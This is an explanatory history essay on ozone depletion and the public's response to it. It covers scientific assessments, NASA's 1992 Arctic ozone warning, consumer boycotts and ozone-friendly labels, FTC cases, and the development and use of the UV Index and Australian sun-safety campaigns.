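Watson also had to stop the report looking like an American document. Adrian Tuck, a British government scientist, said he could not take part in a NASA project, so Watson brought in the World Meteorological Organization as a sponsor. By 1985 the sponsors included the UN Environment Programme and the German and British governments. They could suggest authors and reviewers but did not choose them, and they could not change the text. Where scientists disagreed, Watson wanted the report to give every view and state which had the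 most support.

Watson broke his rule once, when Senator John Chafee asked him directly at a hearing what he thought of regulation. Watson said there should be at least a global freeze on CFCs and a cut of about 20 per cent. He later admitted that this was not a purely scientific judgement.

Watson was less detached in private. He showed European politicians the satellite maps of the ozone hole, knowing they made a strong impression, but told them that nobody had yet proved that humans had caused it. He thought the treaty was necessary even if the hole turned out to be natural. He worried that governments might use the hole to justify the treaty before scientists knew the cause. If CFCs then turned out not to be the cause, the argument would "backfire completely". Rowland had accepted that risk when he gave the map to the *New York Times*.

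Watson was neutral mainly in that he did not recommend a particular policy. He had opinions, and he influenced governments by choosing what evidence to show them. This was probably the right way to run an assessment, but someone in his position could not easily say at the time that governments should act sooner. He said afterwards that they might have waited too long, and that it would have been better to take each step a few years earlier.

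### Susan Solomon

Solomon contributed evidence in the 1980s. She was 30 when she led the ground expedition to Antarctica in 1986, and she led another the next year. Members of the first team detected chlorine monoxide a year before the NASA aircraft did. They lacked the computing power in Antarctica to work out its altitude, so they finished the analysis at home. Molina thought the result received less public attention than it deserved.

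Many meteorologists still thought that the weather had caused the hole, and the dispute became bitter. In May 1987 the *Atlantic Monthly* quoted a critic who thought that the scientists who had blamed CFCs had made "a very serious mistake", and that people had lost their objectivity because of political and funding pressures. Within a few months, the NASA flights showed that the critic was wrong about the cause. But the critic had a fair point about timing, since Watson also thought that the evidence from 1986 was not conclusive.

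Solomon later became one of the main interpreters of the ozone case, a safer role than Rowland's in 1974 because the outcome is now known. In *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks, the two discuss the case's lessons for climate change and other global dangers.

### The Arctic warning of February 1992

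In the winter of 1991–92, about 80 scientists joined an expedition to find out whether an ozone hole could form over the Arctic. They used two research aircraft and a new satellite instrument that could map chlorine monoxide. In January they measured up to 1,500 parts per trillion of it, the highest level anyone had found at either pole. The normal summer level over the middle latitudes is about 20.

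At its highest levels, chlorine could destroy at least 1 per cent of the ozone in the surrounding air each day, according to Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992). At exactly 1 per cent a day, the air would lose 26 per cent of its ozone in 30 days (0.99 to the power 30 is 0.74) and 45 per cent in 60 days. Chlorine stays in its destructive form only while the stratosphere is very cold, so the scientists' forecast of the total loss depended on the weather as well as the chemistry.

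| Date in 1992 | Event |
|---|---|
| Third week of January | Chlorine monoxide reaches its record level |
| Mid to late January | The Arctic stratosphere warms |
| 3 February | NASA scientists hold a press conference |
| 6 February | The Senate votes 96–0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs |
| 17 February | *Time* puts the story on its cover |
| Late February | Satellite data show much less chlorine monoxide |
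| End of April | The expedition reports its findings |

Time reported that NASA announced its preliminary results a month early because the scientists found them so disturbing. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, they said conditions were right for a large ozone hole to form over the Arctic. The press sometimes presented a possibility as a probability, as in the Science News headline *Northern Ozone Hole Deemed Likely* (1992).

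Politicians reacted within days. Senator Al Gore had proposed a faster phase-out the year before, but opposition from President Bush's administration had kept it from a vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Hasten Chemical Ban to Help Ozone*. This time it passed with no votes against. Gore said that "the prospect of a hole over Kennebunkport", the Maine town where Bush had his summer home, might persuade the president to obey a 1990 law that required a faster phase-out if new evidence showed a greater threat. Bush soon brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995.

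No hole appeared over the Arctic, where it was cold enough for the crucial clouds to form only intermittently over 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter. The expedition estimated that about 20 per cent of the ozone was lost at heights of 16 to 17 km, a serious loss but far smaller than in the Antarctic. The following winter stayed cold through February, and chlorine monoxide remained plentiful until early March. Even then, scientists saw no obvious Arctic hole, according to *Ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993), a statement by JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the satellite instrument.

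Sceptics used the episode to question the scientists' motives as well as their judgement. Bailey, who charged that NASA was protecting its budget, pointed out in Reason that Gore chaired the subcommittee that oversaw that budget, and that Gore's book on the environment had come out just days before the press conference. But the chlorine readings were real, and a research programme funded by the chemical industry was one of the expedition's backers.

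Bailey also quoted David Hofmann, a government ozone scientist, who could not understand why NASA had not said that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might make the year exceptional. This was a better criticism, because volcanic particles can help chlorine destroy ozone. The expedition later found no evidence that the eruption had much effect in the Arctic, though it may have mattered further south. But nobody could have been sure of that in February, and the public should have heard about the eruption's possible effect.

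The more serious problem was that the Arctic had started to warm before the press conference, so an ozone hole was already becoming less likely when the public heard the forecast. A better announcement would have begun by saying that if the Arctic stayed cold until March, some layers could lose a quarter or more of their ozone, and if it warmed early, they would lose much less. A warm February would then have been one of the two outcomes the scientists had described rather than a failed prediction.

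"Hole" was also the wrong word, because the milder Arctic winter made a loss on the Antarctic scale unlikely. The expedition's most important finding concerned the middle latitudes, where James Anderson, its chief scientist, said the erosion of ozone was at least as serious as the loss near the pole. Satellite data showed a decline of up to 8 per cent in a decade between 40 and 50 degrees north, which includes much of the United States and Europe. Anderson admitted that his team could not yet fully prove the cause, but the decline had been measured. It was a stronger reason for a faster phase-out than a hole that might not appear, and it did not depend on the weather in a single month.

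### When to speak, and with whom

NASA's reason for hurrying in 1992 was weaker than it seemed. If a hole had been about to open, people would have needed a warning before spring to protect their skin. But a decision about CFCs could wait a few weeks, since the gases last for decades and the proposed deadline was several years away. The agency could have given a cautious health warning in February and left the argument about the phase-out until April, when it had the results.

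In 1974, Rowland and Molina had a much better reason to speak early. Their prediction was about the next century, so waiting for one season's data would not have settled it. They also attacked a use of CFCs that people could easily give up, so a false alarm would have done relatively little harm. The warning was useful even while governments were ignoring it. Rowland argued that because scientists had suspected chlorine for ten years, several groups had already learned to measure it in the stratosphere and could go to Antarctica soon after the hole was discovered. Without that preparation, he thought, finding the cause might have taken another ten years, and by then the air would have held at least twice as much CFC.

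Grundmann thinks that outspoken individuals like Rowland did more than panels to get CFCs controlled, and that climate scientists learned the wrong lesson from Watson. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, copied the ozone assessments. According to Grundmann, its members then felt obliged to stay within the official consensus, which left the public argument to sceptics who did not feel bound by it. In 1999, when part of a draft report leaked, the leaders of one IPCC working group told their authors to answer reporters' questions with "no comment".

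As the example shows, a panel that silences its members while its critics are talking becomes less persuasive. But Grundmann calls his own lesson speculative, and ozone scientists did not have to choose between the two approaches. Rowland also worked on the Ozone Trends Panel, which Watson organised in 1986 with about 25 main members and eventually about 125 scientists. For 11 years statisticians had looked for a loss of ozone outside Antarctica and found none. Watson credits Rowland with making sure the panel examined each latitude and season separately, because a global annual average could have hidden the change. In March 1988 the panel announced that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere in winter, and that CFCs were the main cause of the loss over Antarctica. If Rowland had announced this alone, opponents could have dismissed it as a campaigner's opinion.

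Few people can be both scientist and advocate at once, and Watson was right that the chair of a panel should not try. For everyone else, Molina suggested making clear when one is speaking as a scientist and when one is expressing values. It is a scientific claim that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, and a chemist who denies it should have to produce evidence. Whether society should give up spray cans to avoid the risk depends on a judgement about what is worth protecting, and chemists have a right to an opinion on that but no special authority.

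## Consumer campaigns and ozone-friendly labels

Most people who accepted the chemists' warning had no say over CFC production, but they could choose a different deodorant. Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of CFC hairsprays, deodorants and pesticides at their 1974 press conference (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). In the late 1980s, campaigners in several countries pressured particular companies, and manufacturers and shops responded with ozone-friendly labels.

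### Friends of the Earth and British spray cans

In 1988, ten years after the American ban, British shops still sold sprays with CFC propellants, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth targeted them. In January 1989 Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, told Parliament that aerosols accounted for 60 per cent of the CFCs used in the country (Hansard, 1989). A spray can releases its CFCs as soon as someone uses it, whereas a refrigerator holds them for years. European companies claimed that they had no alternative to CFCs, but the sprays they sold in the United States had been free of them since the ban.

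Shoppers could not tell which aerosols contained CFCs, so the campaign depended on a list of CFC-free brands. Friends of the Earth publicised these brands and threatened a boycott of the others. People could keep using hairspray if they changed brands. Shops could also promote their own products as CFC-free. On 29 February 1988 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's (1988) announced "an ozone-friendly first", a plan to label its CFC-free aerosols and publish a list of them.

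Julia Hailes co-wrote *The Green Consumer Guide* (1988), which sold more than a million copies. In *TV clips CFCs and the ozone layer*, Hailes (2020) recalls that the main solution at first was switching to pump-action sprays, and that executives at ICI were very hostile when she spoke to them. At a 2010 seminar, which McKay and Mouhot edited as *The Green Breakthrough of 1989*, she said that ozone had been a key issue for green consumers because it connected a global problem "completely out of our control" with fridges, aerosols and foam packaging.

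Prince Charles helped by banning CFC aerosols from his household. On 21 March 1988 the MP Allan Roberts cited the prince's example and asked the government to ban aerosols from Parliament too. The Speaker interrupted, because MPs may not use the royal family's private opinions to support an argument, and Roberts replied that this opinion was public. John Wakeham, answering for the government, said that voluntary action was likely to be more effective (Hansard, 1988). He also pointed out that only some aerosols contained CFCs. By asking about aerosols in general, even a supporter of the campaign had blurred the distinction the list depended on.

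Wakeham said the industry expected to phase out nearly all its CFCs "within the next few years". Less than twelve weeks later, the industry had replaced this vague expectation with a deadline about 18 months away. Hansard records that by 9 June another minister was welcoming the industry's recent promise to end non-essential use by the end of 1989.

The industry's trade association later said that 90 per cent of British aerosols would be free of CFCs by that date. The table shows how much national CFC use would have fallen if the amount used in aerosols fell in proportion to the number of cans containing CFCs and other uses stayed the same.

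| Use of CFCs in Britain | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 60 | 6 |
| Refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

A cut of 54 per cent would have met the Montreal Protocol's target for 1998 about nine years early. Ridley made the same point to MPs, but both his claim and the table are based on a promise rather than a measurement. According to Hansard, his successor, Chris Patten, was still describing 90 per cent as the industry's intention on 18 December 1989. The exceptions had also widened. In May a minister had said that they were medical and some industrial sprays, but at Christmas shops were selling novelty sprays that used CFCs because the alternatives available that year were flammable.

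Friends of the Earth later wrote that its boycott "proved that change could happen quickly". The same account dates the discovery of the ozone hole to 1987, two years late, so it is not a careful history. The group did benefit from the public's interest in the environment. Its staff grew from 17 in 1982 to 128 a decade later, though McKay and Mouhot attribute part of the growth of such groups to better marketing, including the postal appeals that Friends of the Earth began in 1988.

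### McDonald's and foam packaging

McDonald's sold hamburgers in foam boxes, and its suppliers used CFCs to expand some of the plastic. Environmentalists and schoolchildren had been confronting the company about the CFCs since 1986, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues. In August 1987 McDonald's decided to stop using CFCs in its American packaging, and completed the change during 1988.

Robert Langert, who managed the change at the packaging firm Perseco, described it in a London court in 1994, during McDonald's libel case against two campaigners. According to the transcript published by McSpotlight (1994), a website critical of McDonald's, about half the foam had never contained CFCs. Of the rest, roughly half switched to hydrocarbons and half to HCFC-22, a related gas that does about 5 per cent as much damage to ozone. If each box needed the same amount of gas, the damage fell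 to 2.5 per cent of its previous level (half of 5 per cent).

Few customers seem to have followed any of this. According to McSpotlight, Langert said they never had "a firm understanding" of the phase-out because CFCs still had so many other uses. He contradicted himself about whether McDonald's had announced the decision publicly, but the trade journal *Chemical Marketing Reporter* covered it that month.

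McDonald's and other chains warned their food-packaging suppliers that they would lose the business if they kept using CFCs. In April 1988, 15 manufacturers promised to stop by the end of the year, under an agreement with the EPA and three environmental groups. The head of their trade association said that the industry "obviously doesn't want to lose these accounts", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The companies used only about 2 per cent of the CFCs consumed in the United States, so the campaigners valued the agreement mainly as a precedent.

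In Britain, McDonald's told its supplier in July 1987 to stop using CFCs and made the change a year later, according to testimony on McSpotlight. *Chloroflourocarbons*, a McDonald's leaflet for British customers, dates the decision to early 1988. The company had started using CFCs in its British packaging only a couple of years before deciding to remove them.

McDonald's replaced foam with paper in 1990, almost two years after it stopped using boxes containing CFCs in America, but some later accounts confuse the two changes. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes started the McToxics campaign, and the Environmental Defense Fund negotiated with the company later, but EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* says that the Environmental Defense Fund organised a consumer boycott that hurt sales and led to the switch to paper. Langert said that the main reason for the switch was a shortage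 of landfill space. Customers' opinions also mattered by then. The Los Angeles Times reported that McDonald's said some studies supported foam but "our customers just don't feel good about it".

### Greenpeace's refrigerator

Shops sold only CFC refrigerators in 1992, so a boycott would have been pointless. Greenpeace therefore arranged for a company to make a CFC-free one. According to Down To Earth's *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993), it ordered ten prototypes from DKK Scharfenstein, later called Foron, an eastern German manufacturer close to bankruptcy. The refrigerator, which Greenpeace named Greenfreeze, used a mixture of propane and butane as its coolant and polystyrene as insulation. West German manufacturers considered polystyrene obsolete, but East German factories had kept using it because of shortages, the historian Sylvia Wölfel explains.

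Other manufacturers doubted that anyone would pay for such a product. A consultant told the *Financial Times* that environmental performance "comes low in the ranking of consumer decisions", according to India Environment Portal's *Freezing the Green fridge*. Greenpeace responded by collecting advance orders. Reports put the number at 43,000, 65,000 or 70,000, presumably because the figures date from different times. The campaign also helped the factory win a reprieve from the agency privatising East German companies.

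The first Greenfreeze came off the production line on 15 March 1993, according to Greenpeace, and Foron had sold 100,000 by September. GIZ's *25 Years Greenfreeze* reports that the four biggest German producers, Bosch, Siemens, Liebherr and Miele, resisted hydrocarbons until they realised that a rival was about to sell a refrigerator that used them.

Governments had agreed in November 1992 that developed countries would stop making CFCs by 1996, so the Greenpeace campaign affected what replaced CFCs in these refrigerators rather than whether they were replaced. Many manufacturers preferred HFC-134a, which does not destroy ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and Greenpeace showed them that customers would buy a refrigerator without it.

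### Lawsuits and lobbying in the United States

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) put more effort into pressing the American government than into persuading shoppers. It traces the 1978 aerosol ban to its own petition. In 1984 it sued the EPA for failing to regulate other uses of CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate them. This made new American rules more likely whatever happened in the treaty talks. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) includes the threat of domestic regulation among the reasons DuPont came to support a treaty.

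In 1987 the NRDC used EPA data to publicise the country's largest CFC emitters, which included AT&T, General Motors, IBM and the US Air Force. Publicity and lawsuits could put pressure on CFC users that consumers could not boycott, such as the Air Force.

### What the labels meant

Manufacturers and shops at first used "ozone-friendly" to mean whatever they wanted, usually that a spray contained no CFCs. Other labels followed official rules.

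| Label | Who set the terms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Ozone-friendly", Britain, from 1988 | The manufacturer or shop | Usually no CFCs |
| Blue Angel, West Germany, from 1978 | A public scheme with an independent jury | The product met a published standard |
| "Contains CFC … which damages ozone", European Community, 1989 | The European Commission, as a recommendation | The can contained a named CFC |
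| Section 611 warning, United States, from May 1993 | Federal law | The product contained an ozone-depleting chemical or a manufacturer had used one to make it |

The Blue Angel was a general environmental label, and CFC-free spray cans were among the first products eligible for it. A manufacturer had to apply and show that its product met the standard, so shoppers did not have to rely on the manufacturer's own wording. But a product that failed the standard could still be sold without the label.

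A warning label works differently, because a company can remove it only by changing the product. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 13 April 1989 on the reduction of chlorofluorocarbons* (1989) asked manufacturers to cut CFCs in aerosols to a tenth of the 1976 level, from about 200,000 tonnes to 20,000, by the end of 1990. It also asked them to print an indelible warning on any cans that still contained CFCs. Neither request was binding. According to Hansard, the trade association in Britain recommended labelling every can to show whether it contained CFCs, which would have spared shoppers from guessing about unlabelled ones.

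Section 611 of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required warning labels in the United States on products containing ozone-depleting chemicals. The label had to name the chemical and state that it harms public health and the environment by destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere. The rule also covered goods that no longer contained the chemical, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, whose buyers could not otherwise have known about the solvent.

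### Misleading claims and their regulation

A "no CFCs" label can mislead even when it is true. If the law already bans CFCs from every spray can, the label gives shoppers no reason to prefer one brand, but they may assume that unlabelled brands contain CFCs. The 1978 American ban covered propellants but still allowed CFCs as solvents and active ingredients, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Some American sprays could therefore still legally contain CFCs for some years. Since 1994, all American consumer aerosols have had to be free of them. Waste360's *Despite CFCs Being Banned for Decades from Consumer Products* reports that the labels have remained common.

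The "ozone-friendly" label was more misleading when a product contained an ozone-destroying chemical other than CFCs. Most people could name only CFCs, so they had little reason to suspect HCFC-22 or the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, it brought its first two cases about environmental claims in the 1991 fiscal year, and both concerned ozone. The companies agreed to stop making the claims.

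Later cases involved bath toys. Mattel claimed on the label of its Barbie Bath Blast Fashion Foam Soap that nothing in the product would damage the ozone layer, but the FTC alleged that it contained ozone-depleting substances, according to The Rose Sheet's *FTC/Barbie soap settlement*. Creative Aerosol described its Funny Color Foam soap as "environmentally safe" and free of fluorocarbons. According to MLM Legal, the FTC accused the company of using HCFC-22, a fluorocarbon. Both companies signed settlements that restricted their future claims.

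The FTC also objected to a claim that was accurate about the ozone layer. A company called Redmond advertised its hairsprays as having natural propellants and no fluorocarbons. The sprays contained propane, butane and alcohol, which help to form smog, and the FTC argued that customers would take the claim to mean that the sprays did no environmental harm, according to a document from P2 InfoHouse. The FTC's guidance (*16 C.F.R. § 260.11*) now treats "ozone-friendly" as deceptive on a product containing any ozone-depleting substance, and gives an air freshener that may cause smog as another example of deceptive labeling. This seems fair, since few shoppers would know that ozone is useful in the stratosphere and a pollutant at street level.

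Britain had no comparable rule when the labels appeared. Local trading standards officers could prosecute false descriptions of goods under a general 1968 law, and the Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, could ask companies to withdraw misleading advertisements. Neither had an official definition of "ozone-friendly" to apply. The government did not publish a code on green claims until 1998, long after CFCs had disappeared from most sprays.

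### Whether labels moved the market

American sales in the 1970s are the best evidence that shoppers could reduce CFC emissions. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFCs released from aerosols fell 41 per cent before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Mandatory warnings cannot explain the drop, because the rule requiring them on many sprays took effect only in February 1978, according to a notice in a file from the Reagan Library (2024). Advertising may have helped, since companies such as SC Johnson promoted their sprays as free of CFCs.

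*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) says that the boycott was so successful that replacements were in use before governments acted. That is true of many brands, but a large amount of CFC, 300 million pounds a year, remained in use despite the boycott. Manufacturers had other reasons to switch. Oregon had banned CFC sprays, federal agencies were preparing to do the same, and hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper. In Mexico, the lower price was enough for aerosol companies to switch without a ban.

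In Britain, shoppers probably affected the timing more than the outcome. The government had already signed the Montreal Protocol, which would make CFCs scarcer, and aerosol companies could replace them more easily than most other users could. But the treaty allowed until 1998 for a 50 per cent cut, so it does not explain why the aerosol industry promised to replace most of its CFCs by the end of 1989. The boycott threat was at least part of the reason. The other likely influence was the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported in March 1988, between Sainsbury's announcement and the industry's promise. DuPont said later that month that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

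The labels probably did less than the campaign. Sainsbury's labelled its cans before the industry made its promise, but the trade association did not recommend labels for all cans until afterwards. In West Germany, CFC-free sprays had been eligible for the Blue Angel label for about nine years when *Der Spiegel* put a giant spray can on its cover, so the label alone had not removed CFCs from the shops. A label lets people act on a concern they already have, and in Britain Friends of the Earth had done much to create that concern.

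In June 1989 the British government said it did not need to ban CFC sprays, because manufacturers were on course to remove them voluntarily. Patten said in December that consumers had shown they could decide for themselves. But Charles Secrett, who directed Friends of the Earth from 1993 to 2002, told the 2010 seminar that environmental groups had not changed the public's behaviour, "apart from a tiny minority of people". The two views are compatible if companies acted because they feared losing customers. A manufacturer might drop CFCs to keep the few customers who objected to them, and its other customers would then buy the new can without having made a choice.

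### Spray cans and the other uses of CFCs

In December 1988 an editorial in a trade journal for paint makers, *Comment* (1988), argued that giving up CFC sprays would save little compared with the amounts used in solvents and polyurethane foam. This was wrong for Britain, where aerosols used more CFCs than everything else combined, though it would have been right for the United States, where the 1978 ban had cut aerosol use by about 95 per cent, according to the Federal Register (1993). *Time* still headlined an article on ozone *Deadly Danger In a Spray Can*, although its American readers were by then more likely to have CFCs in the car's air conditioner than in the bathroom cabinet.

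Removing CFCs from one product also did not limit total emissions. World emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals were stable from 1975 to 1984, according to Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronics. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987. Ridley cited the American experience when he refused to ban CFC sprays, and argued that governments should limit production instead. He was right that only a limit on production could prevent a shift to new uses, but Britain could have banned the sprays as well.

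Campaigners knew that spray cans were only a start. Friends of the Earth went on to publish *Safe as Houses*, a report on CFCs in building insulation, which a minister discussed in Hansard. But insulation and solvents were harder to campaign about, because few people choose the foam in their walls and a solvent leaves no trace in the finished product. Household refrigerators were easier, but they used only about 40,000 tonnes of CFCs worldwide in 1990, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide*, or about 4 per cent of the 1.1 million tonnes the world produced in 1989.

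Consumers could switch to an ozone-friendly deodorant, but they could do little about the CFCs in refrigerators they already owned. Keeping those CFCs out of the air required proper disposal, and much of the gas was in the foam insulation rather than the cooling system. In May 1989 Ridley told Parliament that Britain had very limited facilities for incinerating liquid CFCs and no practical way to destroy the foam without harming the environment.

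## The UV Index and sun-safety campaigns

Shoppers only had to switch to a CFC-free spray once, but the strength of sunlight changes every day. In 1992 Canadian government scientists began publishing the UV Index, a daily measure of that strength. Fioletov, Kerr and Fergusson (2010), in *The UV Index*, attribute its introduction to growing concern about ozone depletion. Many countries now include the index in their weather forecasts, although ozone loss has hardly changed it in most inhabited places.

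### How the index works

Ultraviolet light of different wavelengths differs greatly in its power to burn skin. To calculate the index, scientists measure or model the intensity of sunlight at each wavelength, multiply it by a weight for how strongly that wavelength reddens skin, and add up the results. The sum is the burning irradiance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They then multiply it by 40:

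UV Index = 40 × ∫ E(λ) s(λ) dλ

Here E(λ) is the intensity at wavelength λ, s(λ) is the weight, and the integral runs from 250 to 400 nanometres. *Relationship between ultraviolet index (UVI) and first-, second- and third-degree sunburn* gives the standard weights, which equal 1 below 298 nanometres and fall steeply above that, to about 0.07 at 310 nanometres and 0.001 at 340. Because of this weighting, UV-B accounts for 83 per cent of the burning irradiance even though it is only 6 per cent of the ultraviolet light at the ground, according to TEMIS's *UV index and UV dose*, a guide from an atmospheric data service.

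The factor of 40 simply produces convenient numbers. NIWA's *Calculation of UVI for Smartphone Apps* (2026), a technical guide from a New Zealand research institute, explains that Canadian summer values reached about 10 on the resulting scale. One unit is 0.025 W/m², so an index of 8 means a burning irradiance of 0.2 W/m², or 0.2 joules per square metre every second. A common figure for the dose that reddens fair skin is 250 joules per square metre. Skin receives that dose in about 21 minutes at an index of 8 (250 ÷ 0.2 = 1,250 seconds) and in about 42 minutes at an index of 4. The dose needed varies with the person and the season. According to *UV Monitoring for Public Health*, people usually burn more easily in spring than in autumn, because skin tans and thickens over the summer.

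With an amplification factor of 1.2, a 10 per cent loss of ozone would raise a UV Index of 8 to about 9.1, a modest change compared with the ordinary differences between places. An early Environment Canada table gave typical summer midday values of 6.0 for Yellowknife, 8.0 for Toronto, 8.8 for Washington and 10 for the tropics. Climbing 1,000 metres adds 10 to 12 per cent, according to the World Health Organization's *Global Solar UV Index* (2002), and an unbroken layer of cloud typically cuts the index by more than half.

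The ozone loss of about 3 per cent over the northern middle latitudes would have raised a UV Index of 8 to only 8.3. Forecasters round the index to the nearest whole number, so on most days the loss would not have changed the number in the newspaper.

### From Canada to a world standard

Canada launched the UV Index on 27 May 1992, along with a weekly report on the ozone layer called Ozone Watch. It was sensible to separate the two, because the index is usually high because of summer sun, so people needed the other report to learn about ozone depletion. The index came with advice to cover up and seek shade, which resembled the advice that had embarrassed Donald Hodel in 1987. But by 1992 governments had already agreed to phase out CFCs, so sun protection was no longer an alternative to a treaty.

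The United States followed on 28 June 1994, with forecasts for 58 cities. Officials relied on television forecasters to report the index to the public. They mailed charts to about 750 weathercasters and meteorologists and offered a video package by satellite, according to the National Weather Service's *Experimental Ultraviolet Index Beginning June 28, 1994* (1994).

Dallas Raines, a forecaster at KABC-TV in Los Angeles, refused to show the UV Index. He said it would take 15 seconds of his short time on air, and that he would rather explain why ultraviolet rays are dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *New UV Index to Gauge Sun's Damaging Rays* reported his refusal and much more encouraging news from Canada, where eight in ten people had told pollsters they knew of the forecast and half said they had changed their behaviour because of it. Later surveys mostly supported Raines's view.

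The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners adopted the index in the mid-1990s and published standard categories and colours in 2002. Canada switched to them in May 2004, when 26 countries were using the index, according to Environment Canada (2004). The EPA also revised its guidelines to follow the WHO's. The original Canadian scale stopped at 10, but the international version has no upper limit because values in the tropics can reach 14 or higher (Environment and Climate Change Canada, *About the UV index*).

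Until the change, the same number could have a different label in each country.

| Index | Canada, early scale | United States, 1994 | International scale, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low | Low | Moderate (yellow) |
| 6 | Medium | Moderate | High (orange) |
| 8 | High | High | Very high (red) |
| 10 | Extreme | Very high | Very high (red) |
| 12 | Extreme | Very high | Extreme (purple) |

The new label for 3 was probably the most useful change, because the World Health Organization (WHO) advises sun protection at 3 or above, and few people would protect themselves against a risk called "low". The WHO acknowledges that the colours have no scientific basis and are meant to make the index more appealing. It also lets countries vary the shade within a category, because in some places the index stays in one category all summer. Its guide reproduces a forecast for Darwin, in northern Australia,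 with a peak of 13. Where "extreme" is a normal forecast, the word gives people little reason to take more care on one day than on another.

Garvin and Eyles, who analysed Canadian experts' statements on ultraviolet light, argued that the index and the health messages around it made uncertain science look more certain than it was. They thought this could reflect the self-interest of the organisations involved, or a belief that people need simple, clear messages to act correctly. Their criticism applies better to the messages than to the index itself. The index is based on the intensity of skin-burning ultraviolet light, which anyone with the right instrument can measure, but nobody can say how much one afternoon at an index of 8 adds to a person's risk of cancer.

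### Burn times and daily peaks

Early forecasts often included burn times, which are easy to act on, but these could differ widely for the same index. For an index of 8, Environment Canada gave a sunburn time of about 20 minutes for light, untanned skin, while the *Los Angeles Times* printed a "safe time" of 7 to 8 minutes for fair complexions. Someone who saw both could reasonably have concluded that American sunlight was almost three times as strong. The Canadian figure matches the calculation above. The American one implies a dose of only about 90 joules per square metre, so it must have been based on very sensitive skin or included a large safety margin.

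Another reason the WHO recommends against burn times is that people tend to treat them as a period of safe exposure, although skin damage accumulates even without a burn. Someone told they will burn in 20 minutes may spend 19 minutes in the sun every day and believe there is no risk.

Experts also disagreed about whether to recommend more kinds of protection as the index rises or to set a single threshold. According to the WHO guide, there was little scientific support for adding measures one at a time, since anyone who needs protection should use shade, clothing, sunglasses and sunscreen together. As a compromise, the guide set a threshold at 3 and gave more strongly worded advice from 8.

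Most forecasts give the day's highest expected value, which occurs around midday. This keeps the message short, but it is a poor guide for someone going out at five o'clock. In 2000 Australia began publishing the hours when the index would be above a threshold, which is more useful for planning a day. Phone apps can now estimate the current value at the user's location. According to NIWA, they need stored data such as elevation and up-to-date data on ozone.

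Forecasts also depend on predicting ozone, haze and cloud, and good information on these "is often lacking", according to the *Review of the Global Solar UV Index 2015 Workshop Report*. In 1994 the National Weather Service suggested that forecasters give their audiences a simpler rule, to take precautions whenever they could see their shadow. The rule needs no forecast, but it would also have people in Toronto take precautions on a sunny January day, when UV levels there are low.

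### Slip! Slop! Slap! and SunSmart

Australia's sun-safety campaigns are older than both the UV Index and the discovery of the ozone hole. May and Kehoe (2025), in *From sunburn to SunSmart*, trace medical concern about the country's skin cancer rates to the 1930s. In 1966 the Queensland Cancer Council used a character called the Shady Lady to encourage people to wear hats and protective cream. The Slip! Slop! Slap! television campaign followed in the summer of 1980–81. Its cartoon seagull, Sid, sang that people should slip on a shirt, slop on sunscreen and slap on a hat.

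In 1988 Cancer Council Victoria, an Australian charity, started a larger programme called SunSmart. It ran advertisements, worked with schools and workplaces, and pushed for more shade. One early advertisement, set to the song "You Can Leave Your Hat On", targeted young men. It ran for two summers from 1991 on a media budget of just over $500,000, and 63 per cent of people in the state of Victoria remembered it, according to SunSmart. From the mid-1990s the advertisements became more graphic, showing surgeons cutting out skin cancers.

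SunSmart began the year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so many people who saw its advertisements had probably also heard about the ozone hole. This may have made them more receptive, but there is little evidence either way. May and Kehoe do not mention ozone in their history of the campaigns. Skin cancer was already a serious problem in Australia, so campaigners could explain the need for sun protection without referring to ozone depletion.

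Ozone news more clearly affected how people explained skin cancer. Medical Xpress' *Australians have world's highest rate of skin cancer* (2010) listed Australia's proximity to the ozone hole among the causes. The Spinoff's *Antarctica’s ozone hole causes our high skin cancer rates, right?* (2024) described blaming the hole as a favourite national grievance in New Zealand.

### How many people use the index

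Many people have heard of the UV Index, but few use it. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2024), in *The extent of public awareness and use of the Global Solar UV*, reviewed 39 studies worldwide. They combined surveys of the general population and estimated that 48 per cent of people had heard of the index. The figure was 91 per cent in Australia, 50 per cent in Europe and 34 per cent in North America. Excluding one weak study of 55 people on a Texas island raises the North American estimate to 58 per cent.

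Far more people had heard of the UV Index than knew the day's value. In a telephone survey of 501 people in Perth in December 1999, at the start of the Australian summer, 90 per cent had heard of the index, but only 24 people had noticed that day's level, and 16 could give it correctly. In four Australian studies, 8 to 13 per cent of people said they regularly or often used the index to protect themselves.

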